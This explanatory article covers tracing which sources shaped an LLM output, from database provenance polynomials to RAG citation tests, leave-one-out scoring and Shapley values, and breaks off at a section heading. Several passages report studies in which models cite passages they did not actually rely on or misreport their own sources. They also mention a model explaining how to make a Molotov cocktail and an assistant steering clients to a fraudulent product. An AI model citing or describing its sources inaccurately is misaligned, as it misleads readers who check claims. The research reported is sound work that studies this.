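# Tracing which sources shaped an output through retrieval, summaries, synthetic data and training

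## What it means to trace a source, and an example pipeline

Source tracing, which researchers often call data attribution, means finding out which documents or datasets contributed to something an AI system wrote. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, take in documents in two ways. Developers train a model on a large body of text, and whoever runs the model later can give it more documents along with a question. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) make the same division, and describe attribution broadly as acknowledging that a model in some way used a work to produce an output. The two routes often connect, because one model's output becomes another model's input or training text. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) therefore treats the origin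 of an answer as a process that often spans several sources, rather than as a single retrieved passage.

### From four documents to one number

Suppose a company recalls a product. An agent, meaning a language model that can search, call other programs and work in several steps, has the task of writing up the recall, and it retrieves four documents:

- A, the company's own statement, which gives the number of units as 12,000;
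- B, a news report that repeats A;
- C, a regulator's notice with the same figure;
- D, an unrelated blog post that the search returned by mistake.

The agent writes a summary. A second model, the teacher, turns this summary and many others into 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, and developers train a third model, the student, on them. Weeks later, a user asks the student how many units the company recalled. It answers 12,000, with no documents in its context.

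"Where did this number come from?" can mean four different things here, and a method that answers one of them may not help with the others. Most people would reasonably say that the number came from the company.

### Record, support, influence, membership

A tracer may want an item's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and which steps produced it. In the example, all four documents went to the agent, the summary went to the teacher, and the pairs went into the student's training. Software can write such a record as it runs, and a database can keep it exactly, in expressions called provenance polynomials. But D appears in the record in the same way as A. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a provenance graph of documents and steps. It points out that a log can establish that one agent sent a message, but never that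 the outcome would have differed without it.

A source supports a claim when its content justifies the claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution and define it as a yes-or-no test on a claim and a source. The strictest version requires the source to contain the claim word for word. Looser versions accept a claim that paraphrases the source or follows from it. The result doesn't depend on which model wrote the claim or how it did so, so C supports the student's answer and would do so even if the agent had never found C.

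A source influenced an output if the output would have been different, or less likely, without it. For training data, Worledge and colleagues compare the actual model with one trained on the same data minus the source. They distinguish a change in the model's numerical score for the answer from a change in what the answer means. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source changed the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source contributed. It did not contribute if the answer became 3,475,000 metres, because the claim is the same.

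The same comparison works for a document in a prompt. If we remove A and run the agent again, the change in the output is A's leave-one-out effect. The agent will most likely still write 12,000, because B and C are still there, and the same is true if we remove only B or only C. If we remove all three, none of the remaining retrieved documents is a source for the figure. A tracer who removes one document at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the three mattered.

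A text is a member of a model's training data if the model was trained on it. The 1,000 pairs are members of the student's training data. The company's statement is not, unless the teacher copied it into the pairs or the student was trained on it earlier. A membership test on A could therefore correctly come back negative even though A's figure reached the student through the summary and the pairs. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a teacher can pass on proprietary data it took in unintentionally, which extends uncertainty about its sources to a second model.

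### Cases in which the answers differ

A source may support a claim that the model already knew. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simple facts, each time with a one-sentence document in the prompt. In the paper's running illustration, a model is given a document saying that the capital of France is Paris, and it answers Paris. It also answers Paris when the document is instead a sentence about snow on the hills. The first document supports the answer, but the model gives the same answer without it. (The document may still have made "Paris" somewhat more probable, which would be a weaker kind of influence.) When the document says the capital is Tokyo, the model answers Tokyo, so a document in the prompt can change the output.

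Asking the model does not settle which case applies. In the runs that Afendulev and colleagues kept for analysis, the models named the document as their source when it stated the fact and their own knowledge when it was irrelevant. After the model answered, but before asking about its source, the researchers removed or replaced the document in the model's cache, which stores intermediate results. No report changed. When they copied in the cached state for the question and answer from a run with a different kind of document, every report matched the copied state. The report therefore depends on a trace left by the answering process, but the researchers leave open whether that trace shows that the model used the document or only that the document was available. Citations can mislead similarly, since a model may cite a passage that it did not rely on.

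A source can also influence an output without supporting it, so a tracer cannot rule out D just because it is off topic. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues on questions that a model answers correctly unaided. In over 60% of cases across six models, the models did not use the answer they had learned when a passage, relevant or not, was placed before the question.

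Something similar holds for training data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a corpus of over 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the passages behind a model's factual answers. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their own method was better at finding passages that influence the model's answer. They tested influence by training the model for one more step on a passage and measuring how much more probable the right answer became. Many of the influential passages stated the fact, but others only reinforced the model's expectations about a common name or a type of relation. The two kinds of result became more similar as models grew. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, small by present standards, so the gap may be narrower now, but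 the experiment doesn't justify treating a good text match as proof of influence. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks candidate source documents for a model's response, similarly cautions that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim.

The difference between membership and use at answer time has come before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Like Company v Google*, a dispute over news articles and the Gemini chatbot. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, but that the chatbot had presumably used them to answer users (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The opinion, which is advice and not a judgment, therefore treats the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible and those about answering as relevant.

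### Who wants a trace

Developers mostly ask about influence, because they want to change what a model does. In an example from *DebugLM* (2026), a model explains how to make a Molotov cocktail, and its developers need to know which dataset and stage of training the behaviour came from. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers used influence scores to pick out training examples that made a model more or less likely to become misaligned. They could not work out what those examples had in common, so the scores were useful for filtering data but didn't explain much.

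Rights holders need evidence of membership, of copying, or of both. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging infringement by generative AI. The legal scholar Jie Wang argues in an abstract (*Wang on Copyright Proof in AI Systems*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026) that training eliminates any record of which source contributed which feature of an output, and that courts will have to verify the surrounding conditions instead of reconstructing the link. Payment and credit also have different requirements. Wührl and colleagues note that authors might be paid through a blanket licence without fine-grained tracing, but an author who wants a reputation as an expert needs their name attached to the work.

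Privacy auditors also ask about membership, on behalf of people whose details may be in the data. Readers usually want support, so that they can check a claim. They have reason to check: in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study, journalists evaluated more than 3,000 AI answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems in a third of them.

### Prompts, weights and training

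A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives when it answers, and on the weights (or parameters), the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training changes the weights; a prompt does not. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, put both in one expression for the probability of an output $y$:

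$$P(y \mid x, E, M, T, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the user's input, $E$ any documents supplied with it, $M$ the base model, $T$ the training data and $\theta$ the weights. Documents A to D are in $E$ when the agent writes its summary. When the student answers, $E$ is empty, and whatever is left of the four documents is in $\theta$. Deleting a document from $E$ and rerunning the model usually takes little compute, but removing it from $\theta$ requires retraining without it or estimating what retraining would do.

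Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the actual text a low probability. For a text $z$ with tokens $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ it is

$$L(z,\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(z_t \mid z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1},\theta).$$

If the student gives the token "12,000" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, but at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta L$, lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient. Each example contributes a share of these small movements, which mixes with the shares from all the other examples, so nobody can look up a document in a trained model. Lemley and Cooper describe the weights as storing statistical relationships, in a different format from a familiar database, although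 for some works the relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce the text almost verbatim.

Developers usually train models in stages. They pretrain on a very broad corpus, which can reach trillions of tokens, then fine-tune on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation, and text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data. If developers pretrained the student in the example before fine-tuning it on the 1,000 pairs, the figure of 12,000 could have come from either the pretraining corpus or the pairs.

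### What a tracer can get at

How much of this an investigator can examine depends on their access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has prompts, logs and retrieved documents, but not the model's weights. The model's provider can inspect the weights and the training data. An outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs, and can draw only low-confidence conclusions about the cause.

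They call the firm's position "grey-box" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the same term differently, to mean limited access to a model's internals or its output probabilities, so it is safer to list what the tracer has.

| What the tracer holds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Logs of prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls | Reconstructing the record; rerunning steps without a source, if the same components are still available |
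| Weights | Computing losses and gradients for any text the tracer can supply |
| Weights and training data | Searching the data directly; estimating the influence of training examples; retraining, if the budget allows |
| Output probabilities | Measuring small changes in how likely an answer is; many membership tests |
| Text only | Checking support; comparing answers to repeated or altered questions |

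Real access is patchier than any such list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention investigators who have weights without training data, or logs without the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). A model's input is often lost unless someone saved it, and a provider may update the model without notice, so that a rerun tests a different system. *Diff Mining* (2026) discusses services that return output probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Some methods look for a mark placed in the data before training, so a tracer can't use them if nobody placed one.

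### Error rates

Many tracing methods give each text a score and flag those above a threshold. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of true cases that a method flags, such as the share of training texts that it correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of the other texts that it flags by mistake. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

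*EL-MIA* (2025), a study of membership tests on sensitive details, shows why one number is not enough to judge a test. On a model with 410 million parameters, the best of seven methods had an AUC of 0.58 and a recall of 8.1% at a false-positive rate of 5%. If a privacy auditor ran a test with those rates on 10,000 texts, of which 100 had been in the training data, it would flag about 8 of the 100, along with 495 texts that the model had never seen. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) treats recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, as the measure to use when false accusations would do serious harm.

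A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the source had played no part. A p-value of 0.01 for document A does not mean there is a 99% chance that A was in the training data. Someone who runs a valid test on 1,000 documents that were never in the data should expect about ten of them to have p-values of 0.01 or lower.

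## Recording derivations exactly with database provenance

A relational database keeps data in tables, and a query is a short program that builds a new table from them. Each step of a query has a fixed definition, so the database system can record exactly which rows went into each result, without statistical estimation. Database researchers have developed several forms of this record since about 2000. The less detailed forms take less space but can't always be used to work out what would happen without a source.

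Suppose a database stores the four documents from the recall example as rows in two tables. The table of press items holds row a from the company's statement, row b from the news report and row d from the blog post, which concerns a different product. The table of official notices holds row c. A query lists every recall figure that appears in a press item and is confirmed by an official notice. Its first step, a join, pairs each press row with any official row that has the same product and number. This produces one row from a and c and another from b and c, while d has no match. The second step, a projection, keeps only the number and merges duplicates, leaving a single row containing 12,000. The result therefore requires c and at least one of a and b.

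### Lineage and witnesses

Lineage is the set of all input rows that contributed to a result, here {a, b, c}. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) restates Cui and colleagues' original definition, which sets three conditions for a single query step. First, running the step on the lineage alone must give exactly the same result. Second, every row in the lineage must be able to contribute, which rules out d. Third, no larger set may meet both conditions. For a query with several steps, the system works backwards one step at a time and collects the rows it finds.

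Unlike lineage, why-provenance, which Buneman, Khanna and Tan introduced in 2001, shows that C is indispensable while A and B can replace each other. A witness is any set of input rows that is sufficient to produce the result. Six of the sixteen subsets of a, b, c and d are witnesses here, including all four rows together, and the number can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Why-provenance keeps only the witnesses that follow from the structure of the query, here {{a, c}, {b, c}}. For queries that only select, join and merge rows, Cheney and colleagues prove that every other witness contains one of these.

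Two queries that always return the same results can still have different why-provenance. In one example, the second query unnecessarily looks up the same table twice. A row t then has the why-provenance {{t}} under the first query and {{t}, {t, t′}} under the second. An auditor who compares records from two versions of a pipeline could mistake t′ for a real dependency. A witness is minimal if removing any row stops it from being a witness. Keeping only minimal witnesses avoids the mistake, because they are the same for all equivalent queries.

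Minimal witnesses also show how to get rid of an answer, a problem that Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002), in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, study as the search for a smallest set of source rows to delete. Every minimal witness has to lose at least one row. Here it is enough to delete c, but someone who wants to keep c has to delete both a and b. (BLIP, a recent method for language models, looks for similar minimal sets among the passages of a prompt by rerunning the model.)

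### One polynomial for several questions

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write the derivation as an algebraic expression. Each input row gets a variable. When a query uses rows jointly, as in a join, the system multiplies their annotations. When there are alternative ways to reach the same result, as when a projection merges duplicates, it adds them. In the example the join produces $ac$ and $bc$, and the projection produces

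$$ac + bc.$$

They suggest the name how-provenance for this, because the expression shows how the rows combine as well as which rows took part.

The annotations have to come from a commutative semiring, which is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication. The order and grouping of terms do not matter in either operation, and multiplication distributes over addition, as in school arithmetic. The set has a 0, which changes nothing when added and turns any product into 0, and a 1, which changes nothing when multiplied. It needs no subtraction or division. The counting numbers form a commutative semiring, and so do the truth values, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. These laws matter because databases often rearrange queries to run them faster. Green and colleagues prove that the standard rules for rearranging queries hold on annotated tables exactly when the annotations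 form a commutative semiring.

A tracer can now replace a, b and c with values. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019) describes semirings for confidence scores and security clearance, among others. The table shows some of them applied to $ac + bc$.

| Question | Joint use (·) | Alternatives (+) | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the figure survive without A? | and | or | a false, b and c true | true |
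| Does it survive without C? | and | or | c false, a and b true | false |
| How many derivations are there? | multiply | add | all 1 | 2 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | the stricter | the more lenient | a public, b secret, c confidential | confidential |
| How confident is the best derivation? | multiply | the larger | a 0.9, b 0.6, c 0.8 | 0.72 |

The last result is the score of the best single derivation, not the probability that the figure is right. If the three values were independent probabilities that the rows are correct, the chance that c and at least one of a and b are correct would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.4), or 0.768. Even that is probably too high, because the news report repeats the company's statement and adds little evidence of its own.

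One polynomial is enough to answer all of these questions because substituting values for its variables is a homomorphism. A homomorphism is a function from one semiring to another that preserves addition, multiplication, 0 and 1. Green and colleagues prove that homomorphisms commute with queries, so running a query on rows that carry variables and then substituting counts or clearance levels gives the same result as substituting them first. A system can therefore run the query once, store $ac + bc$, and answer later questions by substitution, including questions that nobody had in mind when the query ran.

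Not every conversion has this property. For example, suppose a rule converts a count to "yes" if it is greater than 1 and to "no" otherwise. Two rows that each have a count of 1 both convert to "no", and "no or no" is "no". But their sum is 2, which converts to "yes". A system that kept only the yes-or-no values of the input rows could not compute the right value for the result.

More complicated queries lead to coefficients and exponents. Green and colleagues give an example with two results whose polynomials are $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$. The first means that there are three derivations, two of which use row r twice, while the third uses r and s once each. With five copies of r and one of s, it evaluates to 55, which is also what direct counting gives. Both results have the lineage {r, s}, yet r alone is enough for the first and s alone for the second. If r turns out to be untrustworthy,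 only the second result survives, and lineage could not have shown this. (They call the set {r, s} why-provenance, a term that Cheney and colleagues reserve for sets of witnesses, so a reader of older work needs to check which is meant.)

Why-provenance would separate these two results, but it drops the exponents. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives the example of a query that finds trips across South American borders. One trip goes from Argentina to Brazil, then to Bolivia, back to Argentina and to Brazil again. Its polynomial contains the crossing from Argentina to Brazil squared, but its why-provenance lists that crossing only once, so a total cost computed from it would miss the second crossing. A system can always simplify a polynomial to why-provenance, and why-provenance to lineage, but it can't reverse either step.

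### The cell that a value came from

Where-provenance, the other idea in the 2001 work, identifies the cells from which a query copied a value. In the recall query, the join requires the press row and the official row to contain the same number, so the query can take the number from either table. If it comes from the press table, the where-provenance of 12,000 is the number cells of a and b. If it comes from the official table, it is the number cell of c. Both versions produce the same output and require c, even though the first copies nothing from it.

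Where-provenance is therefore a poor guide to what a result depends on, but it is useful for carrying notes along with copied values. Cheney and colleagues describe DBNotes, a system in which users attach comments to cells and a query that copies a cell also copies its comments. If the regulator marked its figure as provisional, the note would reach the result only in the second version of the query. DBNotes can address this by collecting the notes that any equivalent version of the query would carry.

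### Difference, aggregation and size

Polynomials work for queries in which an extra row can add results but never remove them. Suppose the recall query also discards any figure that a correction notice has withdrawn, and let e be a row in the table of corrections. The result now depends on e being absent. Lineage handles this crudely, because when a query subtracts one table from another, the lineage of each remaining row includes the whole subtracted table.

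*PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) instead includes missing rows in the explanation. Its example query finds pairs of cities that have a train connection with one change but no direct train. New York to Seattle qualifies, with a change in Washington or Chicago, and the explanation includes the absence of a direct train from the table. To explain why Seattle to New York does not qualify, the system has to show why each of four possible derivations failed, one for each city where a traveller might change.

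Another repair adds an operation called monus, written ⊖, which works like subtraction that stops at zero. For counts, 5 ⊖ 3 is 2 and 3 ⊖ 5 is 0. For truth values, $x \ominus y$ means "x and not y". In general, $x \ominus y$ is the smallest $z$ for which $x \le y + z$. The recall figure then has the annotation $(ac + bc) \ominus e$.

However, monus can give wrong results when you compute a polynomial once and substitute values later. In *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026), the monus of two polynomials subtracts coefficients term by term. The term e does not occur in $ac + bc$, so the result is $ac + bc$ and e disappears. Anyone who then substituted "true" for every row would wrongly conclude that the figure survives the correction. A tracer needs a system that leaves the formula unevaluated, or one that works with logical formulas from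 the start, where "(a and c, or b and c) and not e" is exact. Instead of using monus, Grädel and Tannen rewrite the query so that negation applies only to individual facts, and give each fact two variables, one for its presence and one for its absence, whose product is 0.

Aggregation, such as taking a sum, count or average, is difficult for a different reason: the result may not occur anywhere in the input. Cheney and colleagues compute an average price of $300 for boat tours to Monterey from two tours that cost $400 and $200. The lineage of that average is all the rows used to compute it, but a set of rows can't express that removing one would change the answer instead of eliminating it.

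Queries also filter on aggregates, using a clause called HAVING in SQL, the standard query language. A cautious analyst might keep a figure only if at least two rows give it. Earlier systems either supported such filters partially or wrote the comparison into the annotation as a formula and stopped there, which left no value that a user could compute with. Sen and colleagues define a value by considering which rows of the group might be present and combining the cases in which the condition holds. If rows p, q and r all give a figure and the query requires two, the condition for the figure to appear is equivalent to

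$$pq + pr + qr.$$

A query that looks for two different rows with the same figure, without counting, also has this annotation. The two methods provably agree in semirings with certain additional properties. Six of the twelve semirings compared have these properties, including truth values and confidence scores, but polynomials and why-provenance do not.

Their general algorithm goes through every possible combination of rows in a group, and each additional row doubles the number of combinations. They found faster algorithms for some counts, sums, minima and maxima. They implemented the method in ProvSQL, a working system, and checked their proofs with Lean, a proof-checking language. In the process, they corrected claims in two earlier papers, one of which had wrongly stated that polynomials satisfy a particular algebraic law.

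Polynomials can also become very large. If a result needs one of two rows from each of ten tables, the expanded polynomial has 1,024 terms, whereas the unexpanded product of ten sums includes each of the 20 rows only once. Lee and colleagues save space in this way by storing repeated parts once. Recording may add only modest overhead. In the lecture slides *Principles of scalable data management*, Gatterbauer, citing a talk by Tannen, puts it at about 30% in ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between databases. A system can also reconstruct the derivation on request without storing it, but Cheney and colleagues point out that this is impossible once the source data is gone. Recording at run time is therefore safer for web pages, which change and disappear.

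### A model call in place of the query

Suppose the query is replaced with the agent from the recall example, which has all four documents in its prompt and writes a summary containing the figure 12,000. The software around the model can log exactly what the prompt contained, but not how the model combined the documents, because the model's computation does not consist of joins and projections with known rules.

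A cautious record treats everything in the prompt as jointly used and annotates the summary with

$$abcd.$$

Setting d to 0 makes the product 0, which implies that the figure would disappear without the unrelated blog post, but it almost certainly would not. The product is probably wrong about A, B and C too, since each repeats what the other two contain. The sum $a + b + c + d$ is no better, because it implies that the blog post alone would have been enough. The right expression for this agent is probably $a + b + c$, but the log is the same whichever expression is right. The model might also produce the figure without any documents if it had learned it in training, and no document variable represents that possibility.

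There may be no polynomial that fits, because a polynomial implies that adding a source never removes a result, and in the work by Cheng and colleagues, adding passages often removed one. The record $abcd$ is therefore no evidence about D either way.

For some purposes $abcd$ is still the right record. If D were secret, the company would be wise to treat the summary as secret too, since the model could have used D without anyone being able to tell. But records this cautious grow at each stage of the pipeline. Suppose the teacher writes each question-and-answer pair with 20 summaries in its prompt, each based on four different documents. The record for every pair is then a product of 80 variables, and the record for the student, which is trained on all 1,000 pairs, is the product of the variables for every document that any pair depended on. According to that record, deleting any one of those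 documents would invalidate everything the student writes.

It is better to give the model's output its own variable, such as m, and to store a, b, c and d as inputs to the call without adding or multiplying them. W3C PROV, a standard for provenance records, can express these links. Later steps can then treat m like any other row. If an experiment shows how the output depends on the documents, the tracer can replace m with an expression for that dependence.

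### Data preparation and agent memory

Much of a pipeline is ordinary data processing, which software can record exactly. It can record which documents a filter kept, which version of a page the agent fetched, and where a quotation came from, provided that a program and not the model copied it. If the software merges two identical passages annotated $a$ and $b$, the correct annotation for the result is $a + b$. When a search returns the four best matches, the list of results is exact, but it does not show what the agent would have read without D. If D was one of the four, deleting it would let in a fifth document.

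Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, record such links for the steps that turn raw data into training data. For each step they keep a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever an output row derives from particular input rows. Their methods for filters and joins are both exact. They trace rows through a filter by comparing row numbers before and after it, since filtering preserves them. Joins don't preserve row numbers, so they attach labels to the input rows, and the join carries these labels into its output.

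Steps that generate new rows are harder to trace. When a step duplicates a row or slightly alters it while preserving its identifier, Belhajjame and colleagues infer the origin "with reasonable accuracy". They aim to record a link only where they can establish one explicitly. The teacher's question-and-answer pairs are also new rows, and they contain no source identifier unless the developers add one. An exact record of the recall pipeline can therefore show which summaries went into the teacher's prompt and which pairs came out, but not which summary a particular pair relies on.

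When an agent that keeps a memory between sessions overwrites a fact, nobody can trace earlier answers that relied on it. In an example from Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, a memory lists Alice's medication as penicillin, and a later entry lists it as amoxicillin. Many systems would overwrite the first entry, but TOKI moves it to an audit row, along with a semiring annotation and the time of the change. On one slice of LoCoMo, a benchmark for memory over long conversations, this changed accuracy by 0.86. Wang does not claim that TOKI outperforms other memory systems, because the comparison with them was too small.

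The audit row's annotation is the sum of the two entries' annotations, so the losing source can still be recovered. However, a tracer should not use this sum to test deletions as in the table above. If the source for amoxicillin were deleted, the sum would still be non-zero because of the source for penicillin, which never supported amoxicillin.

Some memory systems use a language model as a judge to decide which of two conflicting entries to keep, and the judge may decide differently when asked again. TOKI logs each verdict under a key made up of the entries the judge read, its prompt, the model and its settings, so replaying the same decision returns the stored verdict. Wang proves that, within the paper's formal model, no system can guarantee consistent replays without such a log, and finds that none of the deployed systems in the comparison kept one. The log does not explain a decision,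 however. If a tracer removes an entry to see whether the verdict changes, the key no longer matches the stored verdict and the judge has to run again.

Likewise, to find out which documents the model needed for the agent's summary, someone has to run it without them. With four documents, there are 16 subsets to try. If 12,000 appears exactly when the prompt includes at least one of A, B or C, the tracer has recovered $a + b + c$ by experiment. Twenty documents have more than a million subsets, and a model that samples its answers may need several runs on each, so a practical method can test only a small fraction of them.

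## Finding which passages in a prompt produced an answer

The easiest way to find out which passages a model used is to ask it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for passages that fit a question and puts them in the prompt. Developers often instruct the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage it came from. This adds only a few tokens to the answer and shows readers where to check a claim. But the model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a citation can point to a passage that the answer didn't come from.

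### What a citation shows

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the document was also retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. Most evaluations check only for correctness.

A model can also answer from what it learned in training, as in the earlier example about the capital of France, and then look for a passage to cite. This is called post-rationalisation. Such a model might name Berlin as the capital of Germany and cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". A careful reader would notice that the document doesn't support the answer. But if the model cites a document that does name the capital, its output is identical to that of a model that used the document to answer.

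To test for this, they took short statements from answers by Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters built for RAG. They appended each statement to a document the model had not cited for it, then asked the question again. When the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the answer had cited it for something else. The experiment did not control for the possibility that the model might have cited some of these documents without the added statement.

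Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added the missing control by also running each altered prompt without the planted words and subtracting the result. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and gave it five passages per question. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

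The control made the most difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. With the planted words it cited them in 79% to 90% of cases, so planting did not raise the rate. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction, since deleting the planted words restores the original prompt. Planting words in these passages moved the citation for 14.0% of claims on the dataset NQ, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth.

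Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia, though the rate for QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, is nearer one in eleven. They acknowledge that in the flagged cases the model may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage it cites now contains the words. The test also doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful, because the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article the first time. The figure is therefore better evidence of how easily a few matching words can move a citation than of how many ordinary citations are wrong.

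Training a model to give correct answers does not necessarily improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. None got better at citing, although the experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. One agent, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The training probably didn't help because the rewards never depended on which passage an agent cited. All the models received the same fixed passages, so agents that run their own searches might behave differently.

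In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal computations that lead a model to cite. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which copies activations (the intermediate values a model computes) from one run into the other. For each copy, they measured how much it changed the likelihood of an opening citation bracket relative to a full stop.

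The decision to cite depended on many components. An early layer matched a name in the document, such as Uganda, with the same name in the question, and later layers carried this match forward. The model's internal state at the answer word was not one of the strongest influences on the citation, as it should have been if the model cited the document because it had built its answer from it. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components they had found by 20%, the model produced over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no change in how often its answers were correct. The patching covered one model and one sentence template. It can show what triggers a citation, but not which passage produced an answer.

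### Removing one passage at a time

An easier way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it and see what changes. Suppose the recall agent now has a stricter instruction, to give the number of units only if a press item reports it and an official notice confirms it. The prompt again contains the company's statement A, the news report B, the regulator's notice C and the unrelated blog post D. If the model follows the instruction, it gives the number 12,000 only when the prompt contains C and at least one of A and B, as in the database query.

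A leave-one-out test has four steps:

1. Save the prompt and the answer.
2. Feed both to the model and compute the log-probability of the answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. Delete one passage, keep everything else the same, and compute the log-probability of the same answer again.
4. Subtract the new value from the old one to get the passage's score, then put the passage back and repeat with the next.

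If deleting a passage lowers the probability of "12,000" from 0.9 to 0.3, the passage's score is log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is 0.02. Scoring each deletion takes only one pass through the model, because the model doesn't have to write a new answer. A tracer who can't get probabilities has to generate new answers and compare them, which misses small changes.

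Text the model has already written can hide the influence of the documents in the prompt. If a figure such as 12,000 occurs twice in a response, the model can copy the second occurrence from the first, so the tracer should score the first. The same problem arises with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning contains the figure and the tracer leaves it in place, deleting the documents may barely affect the final answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore also scores parts of the reasoning as sources, which it calls thought attribution.

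We score the result as 1 if the figure appears and 0 if it doesn't. Removing C changes the result from 1 to 0, so C has a leave-one-out effect of 1. Removing A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score 0, the same as the blog post. Leave-one-out testing doesn't include the prompt with both A and B removed, which would show that the figure appears only when the prompt contains a press item.

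Retrieved passages often state the same fact, because search software selects them for their similarity to the same question. A tracer can handle this by grouping these passages and deleting each group together, but has to recognise the groups first.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes every combination of passages into account. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one at a time and noting how much each one changes the result when it arrives. The Shapley value of a passage is its average change over all possible orders:

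$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages, $\pi$ runs over their possible orders, $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of passages that come before passage $i$ in order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the result when the prompt contains the passages in $S$.

D never changes the result, so only the order of A, B and C matters. In the orders ABC, BAC, ACB and BCA, the figure appears when C is added. In CAB it appears when A is added, and in CBA when B is added. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C, 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 0 for D.

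The values add up to 1, which is the difference between the result with all the passages and the result with none. C has the largest share because the figure can't appear without it, but its share is less than 1 because C alone is not enough. A's value of 1/6 means that A completes the evidence in one-sixth of the possible orders, not that there is a one-in-six chance that the model read the number in A. D's value is 0 because adding it never changes the result.

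A passage's share also depends on what else the search returned. If four more outlets repeated the company's statement, A's value would fall from 1/6 to 1/42, although A had not changed. If sources were paid by Shapley value, the original would earn less each time somebody copied it. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, warns that one step of its calculation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

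### Cheaper estimates

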